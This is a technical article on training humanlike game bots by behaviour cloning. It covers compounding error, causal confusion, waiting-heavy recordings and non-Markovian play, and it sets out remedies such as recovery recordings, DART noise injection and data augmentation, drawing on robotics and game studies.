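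Suppose a developer wants judges to call the bot human as often as they call the recorded players human, to within ten percentage points, which requires D = 0.1. With a million candidate policies and 95% confidence, about 3,400 recorded matches would be enough, however long the matches are. A real network has far more than a million possible settings. If each of the 15 million parameters in Justesen and colleagues' preferred network could take only two values, the formula would require two billion matches. In practice, networks learn from far fewer, so the formula is more useful for showing what the error depends on than for calculating how many matches to record.

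For an expert who always takes the same action in the same state, the guarantee is stronger. The bot's expected shortfall is then at most about

R·log|Π|/n

where R is the largest possible score for a match. If each decision can cost up to one point, R is equal to T and the shortfall grows linearly with the length of the match.

The same work found that expert queries, which ask the expert what to do in a state the bot has reached, have no general advantage. For some problems, no method that uses queries can learn from substantially fewer labelled matches than behaviour cloning needs. That result counts whole matches. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (Li and Zhang, 2024) proves that queries can require less labelling when it is counted by individual states and mistakes are easy to recover from.

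### Do the assumptions hold for human play?

The developer controls two of the conditions. They can train with the log loss, as Pixels2Play's developers did by sorting actions into separate options, and they can use the same policy throughout the match, as nearly all game bots do. A bot with a separate policy for each moment would learn its 200th decision only from the 200th decisions in the recordings, so longer matches would not provide more data for that decision. According to *Learning When to Stop* (2026), earlier work proved that quadratic growth is unavoidable in the worst case for policies that store a separate answer for every state, even when the bot can query the expert.

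The other conditions concern the player, and human play meets them less easily. The strongest guarantee requires an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, but people vary. For experts whose actions vary randomly, the error falls with the square root of the number of matches, according to *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (Cao and Xie, 2026), so cutting it to a tenth could take a hundred times as many recordings instead of ten times as many. The error still does not grow quadratically with match length.

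Randomness makes the older bound nearly useless for human play. At the fork where 70% of players go left, a perfect imitation would also go left 70% of the time. If the bot and a player each choose independently, they disagree in

2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42%

of cases. With ε at 0.42, the bound for 300 decisions is 37,800, though the bot has made no mistake at all. The Hellinger distance compares the probabilities themselves, so it is zero for this bot.

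A more serious problem is that the set Π has to include the expert's policy. People act on what they remember, so a network that sees only a single frame, like NitroGen's, cannot fully reproduce their play, whatever its parameters. A bot without memory also cannot keep to one player's level of skill throughout a match. Missing information can lead a network to rely on a misleading cue, a separate failure called causal confusion.

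Researchers call this condition misspecification, and it makes the length of the match matter again. Rohatgi and colleagues show that even if some available policy is within a squared distance ε² of the expert, behaviour cloning can produce one whose squared distance is about ε²T, where T is the number of decisions in a match. ε² measures the gap over a whole match, not the error per decision. Ignoring constant factors, if the best policy has a squared distance of 0.0001, the trained one could be at 0.03 in a match of 300 decisions. In a match of 10,000, the gap could be so large that the guarantee is worthless.

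A different training objective can reduce this error, but Rohatgi and colleagues prove that any objective that adds up a loss for each decision can still multiply the squared distance by a factor proportional to T. This also applies to methods that query an expert. A statistical method that compares whole matches avoids this factor in principle, but takes too much computation to be practical.

Recordings also don't show which of the bot's unavoidable mistakes are serious. A bot with blurry vision might misjudge both the distance to a wall and the colour of a crate, but only the first mistake would get it stuck. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) argues that a learner that can't avoid some mistakes has to interact with its environment to find out which ones lead to compounding error.

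Human slips also complicate imitation, though how much they matter depends on what the bot is for. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines how many recordings a bot needs to play as well as an expert would without noise, when the expert takes a noisy action with probability η at each of T decisions. For behaviour cloning, the number grows in proportion to (1 − η)^(−T). With noise on 1% of decisions, this factor is about 20 for 300 decisions and about 23,000 for 1,000. If the bot can query the same noisy expert in the states it reaches, the number of rounds it needs grows only polynomially with T.

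Training a bot to play like a person at their best therefore gets much harder as matches get longer, because the bot has to work out which of the player's actions were mistakes. A believable bot should copy the mistakes too, so it doesn't have to tell them apart, and the exponential factor disappears. This is a theoretical reason why imitation may be better at making bots humanlike than at making them strong, provided that the network can represent the players.

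### When actions are continuous

The argument so far assumes that a bot can often choose exactly the same action as a player, which is reasonable for key presses but not for angles. Suppose a player turns the view by 31.42 degrees and the bot turns it by 31.40. If only exact matches count as correct, this is an error, as is almost every other action, so ε is close to 1 even for an excellent bot.

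Small errors can grow, so counting small differences as small errors may not solve the problem. Suppose the bot starts 0.01 degrees off course and each decision multiplies the error by 1.1. After 100 decisions, it is off by 138 degrees. If each decision instead added another 0.01 degrees, the total error would be about one degree.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that an imitator's error in closed-loop play can be exponentially larger than its error on the expert's states. This can happen even when the system is stable, so that the effect of a small push fades by itself, and the expert's actions are predictable and change smoothly from one state to the next. The result applies to imitators whose policies are also smooth and predictable, and it holds for any training method that uses only the expert's recordings.

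In the proof, the learner faces one of two possible systems, and the recordings don't contain enough information to tell which. The actions that stabilise one system destabilise the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both, because each is stable by itself, but it would not imitate the expert. Any policy that imitates the expert well enough on the recordings therefore risks destabilising the real system.

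In a simulation of one such system, ordinary behaviour cloning drifted further and further off course. Doing nothing or acting at random caused larger errors at first, but these did not build up, and both ended up doing better than every learned policy. Learned policies that drew their actions from a more flexible distribution drifted less, and predicting several actions together helped further. NitroGen does both, so this particular proof does not apply to it. However, Simchowitz and colleagues show that if the system itself is unstable, no method that learns from recordings alone can avoid exponential growth in error in the worst case.

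*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) gives a similar result, in which the error can grow as fast as 2^T. At that rate, an error becomes about a thousand times larger in ten decisions. Mathematicians constructed these worst cases deliberately, so we shouldn't expect errors to grow this fast in a typical shooter. The results rule out a general guarantee that imitation will work, but a bot can still succeed in a particular game.

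Developers often sort mouse movements into bins, which makes the log loss usable again. Binning makes each movement slightly wrong, and more recordings cannot remove this error. Cao and Xie prove that the error's effect grows only polynomially with the length of the match if the game is stable and small changes in the state cause only small changes in the policy's probabilities. They also found that ordinary bins are safer than codes learned by a network, because learned codes can reproduce the recorded actions accurately and still make the policy change too abruptly.

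A shooter probably meets these conditions only in some places. On open ground, a view that is one degree off stays one degree off until the next turn, and a player standing a step further to the left would act in much the same way. At a doorway, a few centimetres can determine whether the character gets through or gets stuck against the frame. At a corner, one step can bring an enemy into view and make a player switch from walking to firing. Cao and Xie propose a method that also learns a model of how the system responds to actions. It does not need a smooth policy, but it still requires stability.

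## How can this failure be told apart from others that look like it?

A bot that stands facing a wall may have drifted into a state that no recorded player reached. It may also be repeating its last action, or have learned from recordings in which players mostly waited. The players may have known something the bot cannot perceive, or have been following a plan made seconds earlier. These causes can look the same on video but need different remedies. Recordings of people turning away from walls might help a bot that has drifted, but they would do little for one that hardly uses the picture on the screen.

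### Copying the last action

Causal confusion occurs when a policy treats something that merely accompanies an action as its cause. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. The first network's images show the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes, while the second network's images have the dashboard masked. Both predict the driver's braking well, but only the second can drive, because the first has learned to brake when the light is on.

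A common form is the copycat problem, in which the misleading cue is the player's previous action. Suppose a player in the corridor changes keys every two seconds on average, and the software records 20 actions a second. Only one action in 40 then differs from the one before, so a bot that always repeats the previous action predicts 97.5% of actions correctly without using the screen image. In a match, that bot never moves, because it starts standing still. At five actions a second, its predictions would be right only 90% of the time. This fits Yue and colleagues' remark that copying gets worse at higher frame rates.

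De Haan and colleagues tested this by printing the previous action as a small number in the corner of three Atari games. All their networks predicted held-out actions almost perfectly, but those given the number needed many more demonstrations to play as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, they scored lower despite having a lower held-out loss. The demonstrations came from programs, but the paper also reprints a similar result from an earlier driving experiment in Grand Theft Auto V. A network given the car's past path predicted held-out driving better than one without it (an error of 0.83 against 0.99), but when it drove, it covered about half the distance and had roughly twice as many collisions.

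According to *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022), the typical sign is a bot that plays badly even though its training loss and held-out loss are both low. This rules out ordinary overfitting, which would raise the held-out loss, but not drift, since Bagnell's kart driver had the same combination.

Some researchers deny that there are two separate problems. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), one earlier study attributed the supposed confusion to a shift in the states the policy visits, driven by feedback from its own actions. This view has some merit, because the previous action is a reliable cue in recordings, where a competent player chose it, and stops being reliable only when the bot chooses it. But a developer can still test whether the cue matters by giving the policy the same picture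 twice, once with "standing still" as the previous action and once with "walking forward". If the policy's choice changes where a person's would not, it is copying the previous action.

Leaving the previous action out of the input may not be enough. *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) reports that networks commonly recover past actions from a series of frames. Driving policies can have a related fault, called the inertia problem, in which a policy that receives the car's speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped.

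Malyshau (2026), in *Cortex*, describes a similar fault in a Quake bot trained on recordings from the Pixels2Play collection. When the bot's input included the keys it was already holding, it tended to keep holding them. Hiding this input half the time during training reduced the problem. But over 20 attempts at the first level, the bot played no better overall than a version that never received the input.

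To fix this, De Haan and colleagues trained one network that could ignore any combination of its inputs, then tried different combinations in the game and kept the one that scored best. This worked within tens of episodes on two simple control tasks, but it needs a score, which the designer of a believable bot doesn't have. They also tried comparing the network's choices with an expert's, but this was ineffective on the Atari games. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* concludes that each form of the problem has so far needed its own fix or costly expert queries, and that no fix has been shown to transfer to another form. Yue and colleagues, however, report that larger models and datasets reduce the confusion.

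### Recordings full of waiting

Players spend much of a match without changing their input. *Apprentice* (Zhou, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on nine browser games using demonstrations in which 93.2% of steps were waiting steps. Waiting includes continuing to hold a key, so the character may be running. A policy that always waited would predict 93.2% of the steps in these demonstrations correctly.

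A network can have a low average loss without learning when to act, by giving acting a low probability at every moment. The same is true of the single action that pours the waterfall in Minecraft.

Always taking the most probable action can then make matters worse. Suppose players at a closed door open it with a probability of 5% at each decision, and a bot makes 20 decisions a second. If the bot draws its actions from the same probabilities, it opens the door after about a second on average, but if it always takes the most probable action, it never opens the door. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) reports this problem in Atari games, where cloned policies that made no random choices often got stuck and failed to take the action needed to continue.

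The sign of this fault is a low average loss but a high loss at the moments when players change what they are doing. The developer can calculate the loss at those moments separately, and compare how often the policy acts on recorded observations with how often the players did. If the bot normally takes the most probable action, the developer can also have it sample from its action probabilities instead. If it then walks through the door, it probably was not in an unfamiliar state.

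An obvious fix is to delete the waiting. *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning through Learning from Demonstrations in Minecraft* (2020) dropped idle steps from its recordings and merged repeated actions. But a bot also has to learn when to wait, especially if it is supposed to look human. Zhou and colleagues instead kept every step and gave waiting steps a weight of

w = max(w_min, γ^i, γ^(m−i))

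where i is the number of steps since the last change of input, m − i is the number until the next one, γ is a number below one, and w_min is a minimum weight. With γ at 0.8, for example, a step three before a jump has a weight of 0.51, and one ten steps from any action has 0.11 or the minimum, whichever is larger. This beat randomly deleting waiting steps by 31 percentage points in average success, presumably because the steps just before an action teach its timing.

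Giving steps unequal weights raised overall success from 36.7% to 43.3%, compared with weighting them equally. Success rose from 30% to 95% in one game about dodging obstacles, but fell from 75% to 60% in NS-Shaft, where the character drops from platform to platform. Waiting steps were therefore not the main problem in every game.

NS-Shaft also has a failure that is hard to diagnose by watching. A conveyor carried the character towards an edge above some spikes. The cloned agent let go of the key at the edge, did nothing as it fell, and landed on the spikes. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to an unfamiliar state, because their demonstrations rarely include such falls. But a policy biased towards waiting would have done the same. Testing the policy on recorded moments when a demonstrator steered in mid-air would help separate the two explanations. If the policy steers correctly there,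 a general bias towards waiting is unlikely.

### Information the bot doesn't have

A player may turn back in the corridor because a teammate has warned them over voice chat. If the recording has no voice chat, the turn has no visible cause. Durst and colleagues used game logs for their Counter-Strike bot that did not record what players could see or what teammates told each other about strategy, so they calculated extra inputs to stand in for this information.

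Missing information keeps the loss high at particular moments in the held-out recordings, and in the training recordings too unless the network memorises them. More recordings of the same kind don't help. Unpredictable players can keep the loss high in the same way. At the fork where 70% of players go left, the lowest possible loss is 0.61 if each player chooses at random. But if a teammate always calls out the direction, a policy that hears the call could reduce the loss to zero. The direct test is to add the suspected missing information and see whether the loss falls at those moments. When that is impractical, the developer can show people exactly what the bot receives, at the same resolution, and ask what the player did next. If they cannot tell either, a better network probably won't help.

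This problem is likely to occur at walls. A close-up of a brown wall may look the same whether the way out is left or right, but a person who has just walked into it remembers where they were going. Malyshau saw the Quake bot repeatedly fixate on nearby walls and water. The human recordings contained similar views in which players recovered, but the players sometimes turned in different directions. Malyshau therefore considers both unfamiliar states and ambiguous examples possible explanations.

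Adding memory can supply some of the missing information, but it also makes copying easier. Giving Zhou and colleagues' model one previous step, which shows how objects are moving, raised success from 36.4% to 43.3%. Longer histories did not consistently help, and eight steps made performance much worse.

### Actions that follow an earlier plan

Suppose a player always guards a corner for three seconds and then leaves. Nothing on the screen changes while the player waits, so a bot that sees only the current frame cannot tell how long it has been there. At 20 decisions a second, the player leaves on one decision in 60, so the policy with the lowest loss leaves with probability 1/60 at each decision. The bot waits three seconds on average, but it leaves within half a second 15% of the time and is still there after nine seconds 5% of the time. It predicts the player as well as its input allows,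 but its waits vary widely while the player's do not.

Behaviour that depends on the past as well as the current state is called non-Markovian. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, by Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, reports it in people operating a simulated robot arm. When opening a drawer, they paused at the handle before pulling, perhaps to check the grip. A policy that used only the current view predicted their actions well except around this pause. When run, it ended the pause at the wrong time and reached unfamiliar states, so dependence on a plan can also start the drift.

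The clearest sign is that an older observation predicts the action better than the current one. Across 90 tasks, the operators' actions were easiest to predict from the view ten steps earlier. If people had acted only on what they could currently see, the older view should not have been more informative. In a shooter, human reaction time would also make an older frame more predictive. At 20 frames a second, reaction time could explain why a frame about four frames old predicts the action best, but a much longer delay suggests a plan.

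One way to carry out part of a plan is to use action chunks, short runs of actions that the policy predicts together and the bot carries out without looking again. The researchers compared these with delayed policies, which choose one action at a time but base it on an older view. The best versions of each had these success rates:

| Simulated tasks | One action from the current view | Action chunks | One action from an older view |
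|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 (90 tasks) | 68.9% | 89.2% | 94.0% |
| Libero-10 | 19.8% | 88.7% | 86.8% |
| Robomimic: can | 83.7% | 97.2% | 93.5% |
| Robomimic: hanging a tool | 28.0% | 75.2% | 51.6% |

Plans do not fully explain why chunks help, because chunks helped about as much on tasks where the current view was nearly enough to predict the operator's actions as on tasks where it wasn't. Lazzati and colleagues offer two further reasons. An older view comes from before the latest mistakes, so it is more likely to be familiar. A chunked policy also learns to predict actions from views of many different ages, which works a little like averaging several networks. In the theoretical paper *Action Chunking and Data Augmentation Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2026) also find that chunks can limit compounding error when actions are continuous.

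### Park and Levine's experiments

Human recordings can have several of these faults at once, which makes it hard to study one alone. Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, therefore used scripts to generate demonstrations of simulated robot arms stacking blocks, opening drawers and placing disks on pegs. They designed the scripts to resemble people: the movements stay close to a narrow set of paths, depend on earlier plans, and vary in strategy. The simulator can produce 200,000 steps a second, so a network can train on a constant stream of new demonstrations, and if it still fails, the cause is not a shortage of data.

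In one experiment, which trained networks on fixed sets of 10,000 or 30,000 demonstrations, held-out loss reached a minimum and then kept rising, while the success rate generally held steady or improved. A developer who stopped training at the lowest held-out loss would have chosen a much weaker policy.

Park and Levine considered whether they were measuring the wrong loss. The squared difference between predicted and recorded actions followed success more closely, but it levelled off while success was still rising. The choice of loss is therefore not the whole explanation.

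Networks trained on larger datasets also sometimes did slightly worse. On one task, networks trained on 50,000 demonstrations succeeded a little less often than networks trained on 10,000, although both sets came from the same script. The difference was statistically significant, and it also appeared on a second task with 30,000 demonstrations. It persisted in networks four times as large, with 540 million parameters, so limited network size alone does not explain it.

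It remains possible that overfitting keeps the robot close to paths it has seen. If the policy in effect finds the most similar recorded moment and repeats what happened next, it may drift less. Park and Levine leave this open. In *Demystifying diffusion policies*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) propose that another kind of robot policy works similarly, by recalling the action that went with the closest training image.

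Two other studies support the finding about held-out loss. *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026) trained a robot to move chess pieces. With 100 demonstrations, the held-out loss was lowest early in training, when the success rate was zero, then more than doubled while success rose to 10%. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) found that held-out error fell and success rose as a real robot arm learned from more demonstrations, but that the error did not predict which of several versions trained on the same demonstrations would do best. More data helped in both studies, but the robot arm in the second study learned from at most 200 demonstrations, far fewer than the tens of thousands at which Park and Levine found their small reversal.

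Park and Levine's second group of experiments tested action chunks. Policies that made a new decision at every step failed almost completely on two tasks, even with unlimited data, but policies that planned 25 steps (half a second) at a time succeeded much more often.

Compounding error and dependence on plans probably both contribute to the gap. A policy that decides more often has more chances to make a mistake. Compounding error alone may not account for the gap, though, because a policy that decided at every step from a view between zero and nine steps old also did well, if not as well as chunks. To test dependence on plans, Park and Levine had the script make a new plan at every step, so that its actions no longer followed an earlier one. This narrowed the gap but did not close it.

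Policies that received the previous 24 states had lower losses but often succeeded less, even though seeing past states should help if dependence on the past is part of the problem. Overfitting cannot explain this, because the data was unlimited. The policies may have been copying their previous actions, or a longer input may be unfamiliar in more ways. Park and Levine do not determine which explanation is correct.

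The tasks also needed surprisingly large networks, given that the policies received exact positions instead of pictures. Performance kept improving up to about 500 million parameters. A different training method worked better than the original with small networks, but it also benefited from larger ones, so the original method was only partly responsible for the need for large networks.

The last experiment is the most useful for diagnosing a bot. Park and Levine gave policies identical information but multiplied some of the numbers, such as the position coordinates, by 0.1 or 10. The policies had almost the same training and held-out errors, yet their success rates differed substantially. On one task, they then had the script plan again from each state that the trained policy reached, and compared the policy's action with the script's. The difference between the two actions predicted success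 better than the held-out error did. The measure is imperfect because a different action may be just as good, but the result supports their view that the policies differed in how they handled unfamiliar states.

The simulated arm had no opponent and learned from scripted demonstrations. In a shooter, an enemy can appear and fire while a bot acts for half a second without new observations, so the best chunk length may be much shorter. Park and Levine also measured whether the arm succeeded, not whether its movements looked human. Their warning about held-out loss carries over to games most readily. Malyshau found that longer training slightly improved the Quake bot's predictions but not its play. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020) likewise found that held-out loss was an unreliable guide to how well people thought agents carried out tasks in a simulated household.

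### A diagnostic order for a game bot

The easiest test is to give the policy observations from held-out matches and compare its choices with the players', looking separately at changes of action, doorways and other places where the bot fails. If the policy does badly on these recorded states, drift is not needed to explain the failure. Waiting steps, missing information or a plan the player made earlier may be enough to explain it. The developer should replay the matches in the live game and take the frames from there, because a test on stored video would miss faults like the video compression and resizing problems in early versions of Pixels2Play.

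If the policy passes, the developer can load a moment from the middle of a recorded match, hand control to the bot, and time how long it takes to fail. The bot that has a 0.1% chance of leaving familiar states at each decision has only a 2% chance of doing so in the first second. If the bot freezes immediately in 30 out of 100 trials, something other than gradual drift is responsible. Running each trial twice, first with the player's real previous actions as input and then with "standing still", would also show whether the bot is copying its previous actions.

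Malyshau tried a version of this with Quake. In five attempts from the start of the level, the smallest Pixels2Play model never got beyond the first few rooms, and once stood still for 34.5 seconds. In five attempts from a saved moment 30 seconds into the level, it typically survived the full two minutes, and it killed four enemies in total. This suggests that the model's trouble was partly specific to the opening, although five attempts are too few to be sure.

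For failures that take longer to develop, the developer can next measure how far the bot is from the data. This means taking the network's internal description of the current observation and measuring its distance from the closest one in the training recordings. If 99% of observations from held-out human play lie closer to the training data than the bot's does, the state is probably unfamiliar. The measurement should come from just before the behaviour goes wrong, because a bot that has faced a wall for ten seconds is in an unusual situation whatever the original cause. A small distance doesn't prove that the state is familiar in the ways that matter, since Park and Levine's rescaled inputs show how much the choice of features matters. It also helps to check whether the players in the closest recordings agreed on what to do.

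Finally, the developer can remove past actions from the input and retrain. If the held-out loss gets worse but the bot plays better, the original bot was probably copying its past actions. If nothing changes, a second version that sees only one frame would show whether the network was inferring its past actions from the pictures. That version also loses information about movement, so worse play from it would not rule out copying. Even when removing past actions stops the freezing, judges should look at the bot again, because Pixels2Play held its keys more like a person when its input included its past actions.

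## Does recording more demonstrations solve the problem?

When a bot fails because it has drifted away from its recordings, the value of recording more play depends on what the new recordings contain. Another thousand matches by the same players on the same routes would mostly repeat situations the bot already handles, while a few minutes of people getting away from walls may contain the examples it lacks.

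Recording more ordinary play helps by making the first mistake rarer. The earlier bot, which never finds its way back to familiar states, is lost for 92% of a ten-minute match. If its chance of leaving those states is inversely proportional to the amount of recorded play, doubling the recordings reduces the time lost to 83%, and reducing it to 0.5% would take about 1,200 times as many recordings. A bot that learns to recover within five decisions also reaches 0.5%, even though it makes just as many mistakes as the original bot.

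Recording more ordinary play is a slow way to collect examples of recovery. Suppose players face a wall at close range in one of every 100,000 recorded decisions. At 20 decisions a second, 100 hours of play contain 72 such examples, and another 900 hours add 648. If turning away from a wall takes two seconds, a player who deliberately starts in front of one produces 40 examples per attempt, so 17 attempts, or 34 seconds of play, supply at least as many as those 900 hours.

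Replacing average players with professionals may produce a bot that aims better, but it leaves even fewer examples of how to get away from a wall, because better players rarely walk into one. In the racing and platform games that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell used in 2011, more demonstrations from the expert hardly improved the cloned bots.

### The same number of labels in different places

The cleanest test comes from robotics. In *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter*, Boyalakuntla, Pawar and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm to push objects aside on a crowded surface until its gripper could reach a target. The arm often blocks the camera, so the policy they trained, called the student, sees only part of the scene. It imitates a teacher, a program that sees every object and learned the task from a reward. The student chooses among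 16 pushing movements, and each training label gives the teacher's probabilities for those movements in one state.

The researchers varied the number of labels and whose states were labeled. Every student had the same type of network and the same number of training updates. They tested the students on 511 new simulated scenes and averaged the results over three training runs.

| States that the teacher labelled | Labels | Success |
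|---|---|---|
| Teacher's own | 26,373 | 66.7% |
| Student's | 26,373 | 87.8% |
| Teacher's own | 111,555 | 78.8% |
| Teacher's own, plus three rounds of the student's | 111,555 | 90.7% |

Labelling the student's states instead of the teacher's raised success by 21 points with no extra labels, while more than quadrupling the labels on the teacher's states raised it by only 12 points. After one round of expert queries, the training set had 57,125 labels, nearly half of them on the teacher's states, and success was 87.1%. Training on 26,373 labels from student states alone did at least as well, so the teacher's states seem to have added little once the student's were covered.

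The student that learned only from the smaller set of teacher states reached its limit on steps or travel in 18.0% of scenes and pushed something out of the workspace in 15.3%. After three rounds of queries, these figures fell to 2.1% and 7.2%. Most of the improvement therefore came from scenes in which the arm had kept pushing without making progress, which is the closest equivalent here to a bot stuck against a wall. The original demonstrations average only about 13 decisions each, so drift can cause this many failures even in a short task.

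A developer still needs some ordinary demonstrations, because a student must learn something before it can reach useful states by itself. The teacher was a program that could label any state instantly, and the test measured only success. Still, the result is strong evidence that which states are labeled can matter more than how many. If a developer can't ask an expert to label the states the bot reaches, the next best option may be to put players in similar states and record what they do.

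### Starting players in bad positions

The most direct way to record recoveries is to save moments in which the bot got stuck, load them with a person at the controls, and record until that person is back on a normal route. In a game, this takes little more than a save file. In robotics, somebody has to set up every failure by hand. *EgoRecovery* (2026) describes people who staged failures and then fixed them by hand while a camera recorded their view. An hour of this yielded more than ten times as much usable recovery data as an hour of steering a robot remotely, and adding the data made a real robot better at recovering. Human hands don't move like a robot's, so the system learns the intended correction rather than the exact movement. Games don't have this problem because players use the same controls as the bot.

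*RaC* (2025) treats recovery as a separate skill and adds more recordings of recoveries alongside complete demonstrations, without changing the training method. Game designers can also add recordings as they notice faults. *Towards Informed Design and Validation Assistance in Computer Games Using Imitation Learning* (Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2022) describes a level-testing tool in which a designer who sees the bot go wrong takes back the controller and plays again, and the bot learns from the new recording.

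Recordings that teach a bot to recover from a mistake should usually start after the mistake. If a person walks into a wall 500 times so that the developer can record 500 escapes, a bot that is also trained on the walks toward the wall would learn to walk into walls far more often than people do.

The escapes may also be unnatural. A person who appears in front of a wall with no memory of the last few seconds will probably look around first, whereas a player who has just bumped into it knows where the corridor is. Ordinary recordings contain almost no examples of these states, so the bot will learn nearly all its behavior there from the staged recordings, including any habit of looking around. Showing the person the five seconds before the handover would help. Giving them a goal, such as reaching the bomb site before the round ends, would also help, because someone told only to get away from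 the wall has no reason to hurry.

### Disturbing the controls

Another option is to let people play normally while the software overrides some of their inputs. Suppose a player in the corridor presses "forward" and the program makes the character step right instead. The player sees the character drift towards the wall and presses "left". The recording stores the player's inputs rather than the program's changes, so the bot learns to correct the error without learning to make it.

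This idea has a long history, and the best-known version is DART (Disturbances for Augmenting Robot Trajectories), which Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017) introduced in *DART*. The main difficulty is choosing how much noise to add. DART tries to imitate the mistakes the trained policy will make. It collects some ordinary demonstrations, trains a policy on them, and measures how the policy's choices differ from the demonstrator's. If actions are separate options such as key presses, the best estimate of the noise level is simply the share of decisions on which they disagree:

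ε = disagreements / decisions

If the corridor bot disagrees with the player on 6 of 300 decisions, ε is 2%, and the program replaces the player's key at 2% of decisions, choosing each of the other four actions equally often. For continuous actions, DART draws the noise from a bell curve with the covariance

Σ = average of (b − h)(b − h)ᵀ

where b and h are the actions of the bot and the human, written as vectors. If the bot's errors are mostly horizontal, so is the noise. The developer can then scale the noise up, because a policy trained on few demonstrations will stray further in closed-loop play than its errors on recorded states suggest.

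Laskey and colleagues tested this with four people who taught a robot to push groceries aside and reach a bottle of mustard. Each person gave 10 undisturbed demonstrations, then 30 more under each condition. The resulting policies succeeded 49% of the time without noise, 79% with the noise scaled up threefold, and 72% with it scaled up sixfold. The researchers suspect that the stronger noise was too strong for the demonstrators. With only four people, though, the gap between 79% and 72% could be due to chance.

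In a separate simulation of a walking humanoid, with a program as the demonstrator, the noise lowered the demonstrator's score during recording by only 5%. Handing control to the half-trained policy, as expert queries require, lowered it by over 80%. A match with disturbed controls could therefore stay playable. But small disturbances only reach states near normal play, so they won't put a player on the roof where the bot freezes.

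DART's theory assumes that noise doesn't change how the demonstrator acts, and Laskey and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold for people. This is a bigger concern for a believable bot than for a robot, because a player whose mouse keeps slipping may slow down, keep away from ledges and overcorrect, and the bot would learn this caution as normal play. At 20 decisions a second, one replaced key press lasts only a twentieth of a second, so players may not notice it, but they also may not need to correct it. Longer disturbances that could push a player into a wall would annoy them.

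The formula for ε also counts normal variation in human play as error. At the fork where 70% of players go left, a bot that imitates them perfectly also goes left 70% of the time, yet its choice differs from a randomly chosen player's 42% of the time. DART would therefore add far too much noise.

### Altering the recordings instead

Developers can add the noise after recording, so that it doesn't disturb the demonstrator. In *Policy-Calibrated DAgger*, Wang and Kantor (2026) do this for a robot arm that has to reach a goal through narrow gaps. They first train a policy on 500 demonstrations. When the arm stalls or is about to collide during an attempt, an expert takes over and the program records the correction. The program then shifts the arm's recorded position by a random amount, and a simple controller works out a smooth path back to the expert's route. The policy trains on both the recorded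 corrections and the generated ones.

To choose the size of these shifts, Wang and Kantor estimate how far the policy would stray from the expert's route. Simply running it and measuring the distance can mislead, because a policy that goes round an obstacle on the other side is far from the expert without having made a mistake. They therefore blend the two. Their policy is a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an action in steps, much as NitroGen does. If the program adds only some noise to the expert's action and lets the policy remove it, the result stays close to the expert's action but shifts towards what the policy prefers. They do this in simulation with 13 different amounts of noise, record how far from the route the arm settles each time, and fit the curve

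x = Wσ² / (σ² + r(1 − σ²))

In this formula, x is the distance from the route, σ² is the policy's share of control, between 0 and 1, and r is how strongly the expert pulls back compared with the policy. W is the distance at which the policy would settle on its own, which the formula gives when σ² is 1. For example, if r is 4, an arm that settles one step off the route when σ² is 0.5 would settle five steps off under the policy alone.

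In a simplified two-dimensional version of the task, plain behaviour cloning succeeded 68.0% of the time. Five rounds of expert corrections raised this to 87.3%, or to 89.3% with the calibrated noise added. Averaged over all the rounds, the noise increased the success rate by 2.8 percentage points. It did about as well as the best fixed noise level, which a developer could find only by trying several.

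The best noise level also fell as the policy improved, from 8–16 typical arm steps in the first round to 2–4 by the fourth. By the fifth round, the largest fixed noise did worse than no noise (84.8%). In a photorealistic simulation, calibrated noise raised success from 57.4% to 68.8% in the first round and from 58.1% to 63.4% in the second, but these averages come from only three repetitions, and the results varied widely.

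The expert in these experiments was a planning program. A human expert could give corrections without noisy controls, but a controller would still compute the path back to the human's route. The controller's paths are smooth and stay within the range of accelerations in the demonstrations, whereas people overshoot, pause and change their minds. A game bot trained this way might therefore move like a person on its usual routes but look mechanical when returning to them after an error.

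Simpler alterations change the recorded state but keep the player's action. Yadgaroff, Sestini and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization in Game Agents with Data Augmentation in Imitation Learning*, tested six of them for the game company Electronic Arts. They recorded 78 short episodes in which a person walked to a building in a simulated city, pressed a button and went through a door before it closed. The bot received numbers, such as the direction of the goal, and a coarse map of its surroundings. They made three altered copies of each recording. Some alterations added small random errors to the numbers, others mixed each state with the next one, and others erased part of the input.

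The researchers trained 228 models with different combinations and settings, then tested the 19 that did best on the original level in four changed ones. They compared each model's success rate with that of a model trained on unaltered recordings:

| Change to the level | Models that beat the unaltered recordings | Their average success, relative to it |
|---|---|---|
| Building moved slightly, six obstacles | 16 of 19 | 1.77 |
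| Building almost unmoved, 17 obstacles | 5 of 19 | 1.20 |
| Building moved further and turned, five obstacles | 17 of 19 | 1.80 |
| Goal behind the starting point, five obstacles | 1 of 19 | 1.23 |

Averaged over the four levels, the best model's success rate was 1.6 times that of the comparison model. The averages in the table are too high because they leave out every model that did worse. They are also ratios, so 1.20 could mean a rise from 50% to 60% or from 5% to 6%. The last level is the most informative because it required a route that nobody had recorded, and altering the recordings hardly ever helped there.

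Some alterations hurt performance. Models whose training included maps with randomly erased parts succeeded half as often as the comparison model. According to the paper, scaling, one of the best alterations, multiplied the numbers by less than a thousandth. If this is not a misprint, scaling almost erased the goal's direction and may have worked by teaching the bot to rely more on the map.

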